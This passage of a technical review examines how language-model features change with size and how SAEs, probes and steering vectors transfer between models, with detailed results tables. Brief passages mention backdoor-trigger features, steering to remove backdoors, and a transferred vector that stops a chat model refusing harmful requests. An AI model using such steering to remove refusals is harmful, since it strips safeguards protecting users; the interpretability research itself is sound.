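Huang and colleagues looked for the features behind these results in a model that had learned the comparison task. They found a single direction in the first layer's residual stream that represented the tokens' hidden order. In 96% of cases, replacing a token's position along this direction with another token's changed the model's answer as if the token itself had changed, so the model uses this direction to answer.

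They then measured how well a regression could recover the hidden order from each model's activations. For modular addition, they counted the repeating wave patterns that networks are known to use for such sums. Both kinds of feature appeared sooner in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. Models with these features also tended to do well on the test pairs.

The test of different model sizes used ten comparison-task examples per batch, a rate at which size seems to affect only how quickly models learn. The results are good evidence that larger models acquire the feature earlier, but not that small models could never acquire it from the same data.

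Finally, the researchers measured interference. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and identified the neurons the task depended on most. For each batch, they computed the gradient, which determines how training changes those neurons' weights, and compared it with the gradient for the task itself.

In the 1B model, the gradient from ordinary text was almost exactly at right angles to the task gradient (average cosine near zero). In the 20M model, the cosine averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. Training on ordinary text therefore kept changing the weights that the task needed in the small model, but hardly changed them in the larger one.

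However, a positive cosine means that an update helps the task, so an average of 0.10 indicates overlap, not damage. The loss curves are more direct evidence of forgetting, and they show that the larger models kept more of their improvement on the task until the next set of examples arrived.

These experiments make it likely that interference is one reason small models miss rare skills. It is less clear how much of the difference between real models it explains, because the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters and both tasks are much simpler than competition mathematics. Huang and colleagues present interference as complementary to other explanations, such as larger models being able to represent more or needing fewer examples.

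### What a small model can express and what it learns

A model can *express* a task if some setting of its weights would perform it, but training may not find that setting. The network of width 2 in the example above could store both features of the rare task, and it would learn that task perfectly if it trained on nothing else. When it trains on both tasks, it stores two features of the common one instead, because they reduce the average loss more.

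Changing the mixture can therefore have the same effect as making the network wider. If the rare task makes up 25% of the examples instead of 10%, the utility of its first feature rises to 0.25, while that of the common task's second feature falls to 0.1875. A network of width 2 then keeps the first feature of each task, so it gains a feature for the rare task without growing but loses the common task's second feature.

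The same trade-off appears when language models memorise facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on it. A 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. More training barely helped; at a 20% share, the model had still memorised almost none after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

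Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its loss most, so it learns a fact only if the fact appears often enough in the training data. The minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, so a model twice as large could learn facts a little less than half as common. A simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points, had similar thresholds.

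A 410M model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies in its training data. When the researchers discarded 44% of them at random, so that the model saw each remaining biography more often, its accuracy rose to 39.8%. When they discarded only 37.5%, it stayed close to zero. The model clearly had room for hundreds of thousands of biographies, but each one appeared too rarely in the original mixture for the model to learn it.

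What a small model lacks depends on its training mixture as well as its size. Both studies found that larger models learned more from the same mixture, but neither shows that a small model cannot learn a particular skill.

Huang and colleagues suggest that small models can still learn such tasks in post-training. They base this on other researchers' work and didn't post-train their own small OLMo models to check. The suggestion is plausible because post-training can make a rare task common for a while, but the new skill might displace old ones.

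Whether a small model can learn something new without losing what it already knows seems to depend on how much of its capacity is already in use. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models mainly on English and then taught them Spanish. To protect the models' English, they penalised changes to their predictions on text the models had generated themselves. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A 6M-parameter model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

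This is a concern for transfer, because many small models train on very large amounts of data for their size. In a practical test, however, Marek and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to teach the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell. Small models in use may therefore have some spare capacity, although tests this broad could easily miss the loss of rare facts.

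If a small model never learned a skill, it probably lacks both the relevant feature and the later computations that would use it. Steering can transfer the feature but not those computations. More training on the right examples could in principle supply both.

### How the features themselves change with size

The size of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary doesn't tell us how many features a model has, because researchers choose that size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and argued that SAEs need to be very large because language models learn so many concepts. This is a reason to expect large models to have a great many features, but it doesn't tell us how many more they have than small ones.

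Other studies compare the features' properties instead. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B on the same 688 short texts. Largely the same texts came out as similar in both models. A given text activated about 1% of GPT-2's features but 7% to 38% of Gemma's. The models also differ in age, family and training data, and the number of active features depends heavily on how the SAE was trained, so this comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

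*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, using an SAE design that learns how long each feature tends to stay active as the model processes text. It covers ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters, and uses 16,384 features with 20 active at a time for every model. Features generally stayed active longer in larger models. The rank correlation between model size and the median feature's persistence was 0.93 across all ten models and 0.89 within the Pythia family.

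One possible explanation is that larger models retain more information over long passages, but the study did not test this. The fixed dictionary size could also contribute. It may give larger models coarser features, and broad features, such as the topic of a passage, probably stay active longer than narrow ones.

Larger models also seem to reuse more features across languages. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and the model then answered in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

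*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The study looked for SAE features that detected both of two triggers, one for French and one for German. In an 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible had such features. In a 1B model, none of 10 layers did. The study covered only one model of each size and one kind of backdoor, so it is weak evidence about size in general, but it agrees with Anthropic's result.

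If the pattern holds, a small model may sometimes lack a large model's feature but still have the information. Where the large model has one feature for smallness in any language, the small model might have separate ones for English, French and Chinese. A search for the single best match to the large model's feature would find only one of these. If it found the English one, steering with it might work only in English.

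## Translating features from one model to another

Researchers can translate a feature directly from one model to another, without searching the second model's dictionary for a match. They fit a map that converts the first model's activations into the second's, then use it to convert any direction, whether or not it comes from an SAE. Chen and colleagues did this with three pairs of models, each pair from the same family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

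Their method comes from *model stitching*, in which a simple trained layer converts the output of one network's early layers into input for another network's late layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) argues that stitching reveals more than a similarity score such as SVCCA, because it tests whether one network can use what another has computed.

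### Fitting a map in each direction

For each pair, Chen and colleagues fitted one affine map up from the smaller model A to the larger model B, and another map down:

up(x_A) = M_up x_A + c_up

down(x_B) = M_down x_B + c_down

For the Gemma pair, M_up turns 2,304 numbers into 3,584, and M_down turns 3,584 into 2,304. Both models process the same text, and training adjusts the two maps together to lower

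loss = E(up(x_A), x_B) + E(down(x_B), x_A) + α E(down(up(x_A)), x_A) + α E(up(down(x_B)), x_B)

where E is the mean squared difference between two lists. The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two are an *inversion penalty*, which is low when an activation that passes through both maps comes back nearly unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1.

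The models have different numbers of layers, so the researchers also had to choose which layers to connect. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and connected it to the layer in the larger model whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with its own. In the Gemma pair, this connected layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 33 of the 9B model, about three quarters of the way through each.

The researchers kept the language models fixed and trained the maps to match activations from 180,000 samples of web text. This takes less computation than training the maps to make a stitched model predict text well, which would have required computing gradients through all the late layers.

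### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

With both maps in hand, an SAE trained on the small model can process the large model's activations in three steps: map the activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. The feature strengths are

f = σ(W_enc (M_down x_B + c_down) + b_enc)

where σ is whatever rule the SAE uses to silence weak features, such as TopK or JumpReLU. The reconstruction is

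x̂_B = M_up (W_dec f + b_dec) + c_up

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary SAE for the large model, with these weights:

| Part | New value |
|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | W_enc M_down |
| Encoder bias | W_enc c_down + b_enc |
| Decoder matrix | M_up W_dec |
| Decoder bias | M_up b_dec + c_up |

This works because everything outside σ is affine, and one affine step followed by another is still affine. The new SAE has the same number of features as the old one, in the same order. Each feature's direction d becomes M_up d, and its encoder row is multiplied by M_down.

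So a direction that changes a model and a direction that detects something need different maps. A steering vector v moves like a column of the decoder. The constant shift cancels out, because adding v in the small model moves the translated activation by

(M_up (x_A + v) + c_up) − (M_up x_A + c_up) = M_up v

A *probe* is a direction that researchers use to detect a concept by measuring how far an activation lies along it. Like a row of the encoder, a probe can be transferred from the small model to the large one using the map from large to small. Researchers map the large model's activation into the small model's space and apply the probe there.

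### What a smaller space can hold

A transferred SAE has a *rank limit*. M_down maps the 9B model's activations from 3,584 dimensions to 2,304, so it sends at least 1,280 independent directions to zero, and the SAE can't respond to anything along them. Each feature direction in the output is M_up times a 2,304-dimensional vector, so together the directions span at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions, however many features there are. The reconstruction will miss anything the 9B model represents outside that subspace.

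Moving features from the large model to the small one causes a different problem, which is easiest to see with three dimensions and two. Suppose the large model has three features at right angles:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1)

A map that drops the third number would erase d₃. A better one sends d₁ to (1, 0), d₂ to (0, 1) and d₃ to (0.6, 0.8), which keeps all three. But d₃ at strength 2 and 1.2 d₁ + 1.6 d₂, which are different activations in the large model, both become (1.2, 1.6) in the small one.

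Superposition reduces the loss. If only one of the three features is active at a time, (1.2, 1.6) must be d₃ at strength 2, and an SAE that keeps only the largest entry will recover it. Similarly, many thousands of features from a 9B model could all have directions in the 2B model's space, but they would be more crowded there and interfere with each other more often.

An affine map can't take advantage of this on its own. M_up can only map two numbers to points on a plane, so an activation that is mapped down to two dimensions and back up permanently loses a dimension. Recovering the third feature takes a non-linear step, like the one in an SAE's encoder. In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), affine maps from Qwen3 8B and 30B to the space of the 1.7B model and back preserved about 58% and 69% of the variance in activations, respectively.

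Transfer also requires the small model's later layers to use the feature once it has been mapped into that model's space, and the mapping does not change those layers' weights.

### Starting in one model and finishing in the other

Chen and colleagues tested the later layers by building hybrids. They ran one model up to the connection, mapped its activations across, and let the other model finish. They also sent the large model's activations down to the small model's space and straight back up before the large model continued. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token of web text, where lower is better:

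| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small model starts, large finishes | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large model starts, small finishes | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Large model, with a detour through the small space | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

When the early layers of Gemma 2 9B fed the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, the loss was 2.73. The 2B model alone has a loss of 2.52, so replacing its early layers with those of a better model made it worse. The Pythia and GPT-2 pairs show the same pattern, and no hybrid had a lower loss than the small model in its pair, whichever model supplied the early layers.

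This counts against the argument that a small model should behave like a large one if the large model's features are active in it at the right moments. A steering vector adds only one direction, whereas these hybrids gave the small model's late layers everything an affine map could carry from the large model, on every token, and the predictions still got worse.

When GPT-2 medium's activations were mapped into GPT-2 small's space and back, GPT-2 medium had a loss of 2.81, close to its usual 2.77. The smaller space therefore had room for nearly everything GPT-2 medium's late layers needed. GPT-2 small's late layers had a loss of 3.35 when given the same mapped activations, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the higher loss, at least in this pair. The Gemma pair is less clear, because the same round trip raised the 9B model's loss to 2.66, which is already worse than the 2B model's.

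However, the test is seriously limited because the downward map is trained to reproduce the small model's activations. If it did this perfectly, the late layers would receive their usual input, and the Gemma hybrid would score 2.52. Any improvement on that score would have to come from information the map carries over despite its main training target, for example because of the inversion penalty. So the experiment shows that a map fitted to match activations doesn't improve the small model, but it doesn't rule out that another kind of map could.

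Work on image models gives some reason to think that training the connecting layer differently would help. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on the task itself, classifying small photographs, and found that the early layers of a wider network improved a thinner one. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, matched activations at the connection, as Chen and colleagues did. The tiny mismatch there grew much larger by the output, especially when the connection was in an early layer. Training the connecting layer to match the second model's final activations reduced the output error and improved accuracy.

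These results may not hold for language models. A classifier chooses one label per image, while a language model's late layers have to produce a whole distribution over tokens. The problem Mai and colleagues found is also worst for early connections, and the Gemma models connect late. Still, repeating the Gemma experiment with a map trained on next-token prediction would be a much fairer test.

The loss figures also average over ordinary text, most of which doesn't require the large model's rarer skills. A hybrid could in principle predict web text worse than the 2B model but do better on some kind of mathematics problem.

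Even a successful hybrid of this sort would need a lot of compute, because it has to run the large model's early layers. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests the extreme case, connecting the models at the very end. Llama 3 8B did everything except the final step of turning activations into token scores, which used the output matrix of Llama 3.2 1B. This hybrid scored 58% on a sample of 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same as the 8B model and well above the 1B model's 42%. The opposite arrangement, in which the 1B model did everything but the final step, scored 36%, so the ability stayed with the model that did most of the computation.

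### How well the transferred autoencoders work

Chen and colleagues also used the formulas above to move SAEs from the small model of each pair to the large one, and tested them without further training. *Added loss* is how much worse the language model's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
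|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs are better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model. The rank limit explains part of this gap, but it can't explain all of it for GPT-2. There, mapping activations into the small model's space and back adds only 0.04 to the loss and the original SAE adds only 0.08, yet the transferred SAE adds 0.96.

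One possible explanation is that the downward map stores some of the large model's information in directions that the small model hardly uses, where the upward map can recover it. An SAE trained on the small model's normal activations would have no features for those directions, so it would discard that information. The small model's late layers might also process the information incorrectly, which would help explain why the GPT-2 hybrid did so badly.

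The transferred SAEs are a useful starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE that started from transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This saving accounts for the computation used to fit the maps, which was only about 1% of that needed for a full SAE training run. The features also rotated less during training, which suggests that many of them started near their final directions.

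The saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. By the paper's estimates, training that SAE takes about two thirds as much compute as training the large model's SAE from scratch, so someone who only wants the large model's SAE saves nothing. The method is also less worthwhile for small dictionaries, where the maps account for a larger share of the total compute. It could save a lot for a company that releases SAEs for a whole family of models.

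### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

In the Pythia pair, a probe trained on the 70M model's activations was applied to the 160M model's activations after they had been mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification tasks, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model. Without retraining, probes that used only a few SAE features did better than chance on most tasks, but not on identifying natural languages or programming languages. After retraining on the same transferred features, they almost matched probes built from the larger model's own SAE.

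Steering is the harder test, and here Chen and colleagues used ordinary steering vectors rather than SAE features. They made one for each of 20 European languages from a Gemma model's activations on translated text, moved it to the other model and used it to steer answers to 163 English prompts. The steering sets the activation's position along the direction to a fixed value, which they measured afresh in the receiving model. These are some of the results for the 2B model, as the percentage of answers in the intended language:

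| | 2B model's own vector | Vector from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 |
| French | 83 | 77 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 |
| Polish | 62 | 18 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 |

Across all 20 languages, the average was 54% with the 2B model's own vectors and 29% with vectors from the 9B model. The 2B model didn't do better with the 9B model's vector than with its own for any language, so it gained nothing from using a larger model as the source. The test checked only the answer's language, not its quality.

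With its own vector, the 2B model answers in Latvian half the time, so it has a usable direction for Latvian that the map missed. Chen and colleagues found that vectors transferred better for languages that are common in web text. This fits with how the maps were trained, since they used web text, where errors on Latvian would hardly affect the loss. When a direction moved into a small model has no effect, the map may be at fault, and the small model may still have the capability.

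Moving vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model gave similarly uneven results. German transferred almost perfectly, but Greek fell from 87% to 4%. For French, the 2B model's vector scored 69% in the 9B model, while the 9B model's own vector scored only 9%. The most likely reason is a problem with the 9B model's own vector or its strength, since the model can write French.

Vectors for following format instructions, such as writing in capital letters, gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues tested these vectors on the chat versions of the two Gemma models, using newly fitted maps. The transferred vectors never outperformed the native ones. Vectors transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model were generally weak, even for many instructions where the native vectors worked well. Vectors for upper and lower case transferred most easily from the 9B model to the 2B model.

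The researchers suspect the maps were the problem again. They computed each vector at the last token of the prompt, soon after the special tokens that mark whose turn it is in a chat. Those tokens don't occur in ordinary web text, so the maps never learned to translate them. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, which made their vectors noisy.

A comparison across model families suggests that the difference between detecting and steering is fairly general. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. The transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native vectors' effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the matching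 probe.

Nine of those 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and imperfect maps may explain part of the loss in steering. But the tendency agrees with what Ognev and colleagues found for their shared dictionary, where labels carried over better than effects on output.

### Structural and semantic features

Some kinds of SAE feature translate better than others. To sort them, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but completely changing the meaning. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature *structural* if it was active on the original and all five rewrites, and *semantic* if it was active on only some of them. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for fruit would be semantic.

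They then measured how similarly each feature behaved before and after the move. On every token, they multiplied the feature's strength by its direct effect on the score of the token that came next, then correlated the results between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features split into a group that transferred very well and a group that hardly transferred.

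Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the features that handle grammar stay much the same. This is plausible and fits the evidence that small models tend to miss what is rare. But the experiment started from the small model's features, so it couldn't detect any that only the large model has. Structural features are also active on more tokens, so fitting the maps favours preserving them. A feature for the word "French" might transfer badly simply because the word is uncommon.

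Even a feature that transfers well can take on an additional role in the new model. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, by directing the head's attention to the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the translated feature still switches off a head, but it also switches on a different one.

### Using small models to steer large ones

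Why should an affine map between two models work at all? Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that it should whenever two models share a tokeniser and training data. They imagine a universal space of features, larger than either model's activation space. If u is the universal representation of some text, a source model S and a target model T each hold a compressed version of it:

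x_S = P_S u + b_S

x_T = P_T u + b_T

An affine map from S to T undoes P_S as far as possible, then applies P_T. It can't restore what P_S discarded, just as no map could restore the third dimension in the example above, so it is exact only if the source also represents everything the target does. For a small source and a large target, this means assuming that the large model has no features the small one lacks.

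The paper's direct evidence for a universal space is weak because it depends on an arbitrary pairing of features from separately trained SAEs. Bello and colleagues took SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each with 16,384 features, and fitted a linear map that predicts each direction in the 2B dictionary from the direction with the same index in the 9B dictionary. They treat the remaining error, a norm of about 114, as a sign that the dictionaries are close to linearly related.

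The error is also about as large as expected by chance. The 2B dictionary has 16,384 directions, each of length 1, so its norm is √16,384 = 128. A linear map from 3,584 dimensions can fit about 3,584 ÷ 16,384, or 22%, of the squared norm of an unrelated dictionary, which leaves an error of about 113. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices, but that could easily happen if the random entries were larger than the real ones.

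The steering experiments are more convincing. On most of the tasks tested, vectors from the 2B model shifted the 9B model's answers to multiple-choice questions much as the 9B model's own vectors did. A vector that stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests also worked when transferred in either direction between the two sizes, though this was tested with only 15 responses at each steering strength.

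Bello and colleagues did use SAE features in one experiment. They picked features for capital letters, dogs and French from the 2B model's dictionary and fitted a map from the 2B model's feature strengths directly to the 9B model's activations. Steering the 9B model this way worked better than translating directions between the two activation spaces. This is evidence that SAE features can carry a behaviour between models of different sizes, but the behaviours were simple and the transfer was from the small model to the large one.

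Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, also mainly use small models to steer larger ones. They moved steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to remove backdoors and to change whether a model refuses harmful prompts. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team relied mostly on non-linear maps and had mixed or negative results with affine ones, so the success of affine maps within the Gemma 2 family may not be typical.

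Moving a vector from a small model to a large one is easier than the reverse, and finding the vector takes less computation in a small model. The large model can already write in French or refuse a request, so the vector only has to trigger the behaviour. Vitenko took a direction that makes Qwen3 1.7B double-check its reasoning less often and mapped it into models with up to 235 billion parameters. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened their output by 30–35% on a set of mathematics problems, while random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer. It did not make the larger models better at mathematics, and their accuracy on harder competition problems fell by 3 to 6 percentage points.

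## Steering a small model with directions taken from a larger one

To find out whether a large model's direction can make a small model more capable, researchers have to steer the small model and count its correct answers, since a model can answer in German or shorten its reasoning without becoming more capable. Balasubramanian and colleagues published the most extensive test of this kind in April 2026. Within several model families, they transferred directions for step-by-step and mathematical reasoning from larger models to smaller ones and from smaller models to larger ones. The directions were ordinary steering vectors, and the method didn't use an SAE at any stage.

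### The Master Key Hypothesis

The test is based on the Master Key Hypothesis, which in symbols is

P₂(v₂) ≈ f(P₁(v₁))

Here v₁ is the direction that produces a capability at some layer of one model, and v₂ is the direction that produces it at a corresponding layer of another. P₁ and P₂ reduce the two directions to the same small number of coordinates, and f is a linear map between those coordinates. If the hypothesis is true, anyone who has found v₁ can calculate v₂ without training the second model.

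"Capability" here means any measurable behaviour that a model shows consistently across similar questions and prompts, including writing out its working.

### How UNLOCK works

The method, called UNLOCK, starts with two versions of the source model: an "unlocked" one that shows the capability and a "locked" one that mostly doesn't. These can be the same model with two different prompts, or a post-trained model and its base model. UNLOCK then has three steps:

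1. **Subtract.** Record both versions' activations at the last token of n questions, and average the differences at each layer:

   v_S = average of (h_unlocked − h_locked)

2. **Align.** Run the locked source and the target on the same questions, and stack their activations into matrices X_S and X_T with one row per question. Put the k main directions of each matrix into the columns of V_S and V_T. Fit the k × k matrix W that minimises

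   ‖X_S V_S W − X_T V_T‖²

   and use it to map the direction into the target:

   v_T = V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v_S

3. **Add.** At every layer of the target, add the mapped direction to the activation h and restore the original length:

   h′ = h/‖h‖ + α v_T/‖v_T‖

   new activation = ‖h‖ × h′/‖h′‖

The method pairs layers by relative depth, so layer 16 of a 32-layer target receives a direction from layer 20 of a 40-layer source. If α is 0.1 and the direction is perpendicular to the activation, each addition turns the activation by just under 6 degrees. Instead of averaging the differences in step 1, UNLOCK can use their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most from question to question.

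Chen and colleagues' affine maps translate whole activations, whereas UNLOCK maps only k coordinates and never needed more than 1,024 questions. Raising k improved the alignment up to about 128, above which it started to overfit. With k at 512, one steered model worked through an English problem step by step in Chinese.

The second step also limits what UNLOCK can transfer. The mapped direction is always a combination of the k main directions in the target's own activations, so the method can't introduce a direction that was absent from those activations on those questions. This makes it better suited to activating capabilities the target already has than to adding new ones.

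### Step-by-step reasoning compared with a prompt

For step-by-step reasoning, the two versions of the source model were the same base model given different prompts. One prompt asked only for the answer, and the other encouraged the model to think step by step. The target model received the answer-only prompt, so any extra working had to come from the steering. One question asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Qwen1.5-14B answered 180 without steering. With a direction from the 7B model, it wrote out the multiplication and got 540.

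The results for moving the direction down from the 14B model to the 7B model look impressive until one compares them with a prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems:

| | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answer-only prompt | 9.2 | 8.0 | 44.0 |
| 7B, answer-only prompt, steered from 14B | 56.0 | 20.1 | 70.3 |
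| 7B, step-by-step prompt | 64.4 | 17.9 | 73.0 |
| 14B, step-by-step prompt | 77.3 | 26.8 | 79.0 |

On GSM8K, steering closes 69% of the gap between the 7B model with the answer-only prompt and the 14B model with the step-by-step prompt, but giving the 7B model the step-by-step prompt without steering closes 81%. When both models get the step-by-step prompt, the gap due to size is 12.9 points. The steered 7B model scores 8.4 points below the unsteered 7B model with that prompt.

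The exception is MATH, where steering beat the prompt by 2.2 points, about a quarter of the remaining gap to the 14B model. This could be a real advantage of steering, but the researchers tuned the steering separately for each test and used only one wording of the prompt, so a better prompt might have done as well.

Steering the Gemma 2 2B model with a direction from the 9B model raised its scores by only 1.6 points on average. The reverse transfer raised the 9B model's scores by 44.4 points, including a rise from 3.0% to 60.1% on GSM8K.

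### Why small-to-large transfer looks easier

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because large models contain the mechanisms of small ones and more. A direction from a small model can then activate a mechanism that the large model already has, while a small model may lack the capacity for the reasoning that a large model's direction requires.

A simpler explanation is that steering acts like a prompt, so the gain depends on how much the target model benefits from writing out its steps. The researchers partly accept this. They compare UNLOCK to prompting and note that the step-by-step prompt helps Gemma 2 9B far more than Gemma 2 2B. But if this explains the whole asymmetry, the size of the source model should hardly matter.

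The full results allow a test, because they include the prompt's effect on every target. The gains below are averages over the three tests, in points, compared with the answer-only prompt:

| Target | Source | Gain from prompt | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14B | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 7B | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7B | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | −0.3 | −0.2 |
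| Qwen3 4B | 8B | −4.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4B | −0.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 7B | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1B | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13B | 25.6 | 15.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 7B | 21.6 | 10.3 |

The gain from transfer and the gain from the prompt have a correlation of 0.96. Small-to-large transfers gained 4.0 points more on average than large-to-small ones, but the prompt also helped their target models by 3.8 points more, so the direction of transfer explains almost none of the difference.

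The asymmetry reverses in Qwen2.5, where the 1.5B model gains 32.1 points from the 7B model's direction and the 7B model gains nothing from the 1.5B model's. The 7B model often writes out its working even when the prompt asks only for the answer, so it already scores 85.2% on GSM8K and has little to gain. The 1.5B model can reason step by step but doesn't unless something prompts it to.

These results are compatible with the idea that large models contain the mechanisms of small ones. Gemma 2 2B gains little from either the prompt or the steering, as one would expect if it lacked the ability. But the asymmetry seems to come from differences between the target models, so it isn't good evidence that directions transfer better from small models to large ones than the reverse.

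### What the source model contributes

In OLMo 2, the 7B model scored 63.4% on GSM8K with a direction from the 1B model and 36.1% with one from the 13B model. If a direction carried some of its source model's ability, the 13B direction should have helped more. Tuning produced very different settings in the two cases, so the result doesn't show that small sources are better, but it gives no sign that a large source helps.

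Gemma 2 9B gained an average of 44.4 points with a direction from Gemma 2 2B and 44.6 with one from Qwen1.5-14B, a larger model from another family. The 2B model does badly on these problems with either prompt, so its direction could carry little mathematical ability, but it could carry the difference between answering at once and starting to write out the working.

In some of the experiments, the source model determined only a plus or minus sign at each layer. If k is 1, V_T contains a single direction, so the mapped vector must point either along it or directly against it, whatever the source's vector was. According to the paper's list of best settings, k was 1 when Gemma 2 9B, steered from the 2B model, rose from 21.0% to 74.3% on SVAMP. It was also 1 when OLMo 2 7B, steered from the 13B model, rose from 10.0% to 36.1% on GSM8K. If the published formulas are complete, these gains came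 from pushing each target along the main direction of its own activations.

The UNLOCK experiments lack two useful controls. One is to steer each target model with a direction computed from its own two prompts and tuned in the same way. If that worked equally well, the second model would be unnecessary. The other control is a random direction with the same amount of tuning. Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred vectors with the target model's own for truthfulness and sentiment, and the transferred vectors usually did worse.

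### Mathematical reasoning

The results of the second set of experiments are harder to attribute to prompting, because every model received the step-by-step prompt. The source's locked version was a base model and its unlocked version was the same model after post-training, so the direction represented the effect of post-training. The right comparison for the steered target is therefore its own post-trained version.

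Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the directions in two ways. *Test-task* directions came from 32 questions set aside from each test, which also served to fit the map and tune the settings. *General* directions came from MATH, and the researchers applied them to all four tests without changing them. These are the results for steering Qwen3-4B with directions from the 14B model:

| | AGIEval Math | DeepMind Math | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
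|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 52.3 | 71.3 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 42.7 |
| Steered, test-task direction | 58.9 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 47.0 |
| Steered, general direction | 49.5 | 72.9 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 42.2 |
| 4B post-trained | 75.6 | 88.4 | 31.5 | 39.8 | 58.8 |

The test-task direction adds 4.3 points, 27% of what the 4B model gains from its own post-training. The general direction lowers the average by half a point. If the 14B model's direction represented mathematical ability in general, it should help on tests other than the one that supplied the examples.

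Other large-to-small transfers gave similarly modest gains, shown here as averages over the same four tests:

| Target | Source | Base | Test-task direction | General direction | Own post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7B | 25.5 | 29.5 | 29.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8B | 42.7 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12B | 10.8 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 45.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 8B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 53.4 |

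Qwen2.5 1.5B was the only target that gained more from steering than from its own post-training, which had added only 2.1 points. For the other three, post-training added at least four times as much as the best steering result.

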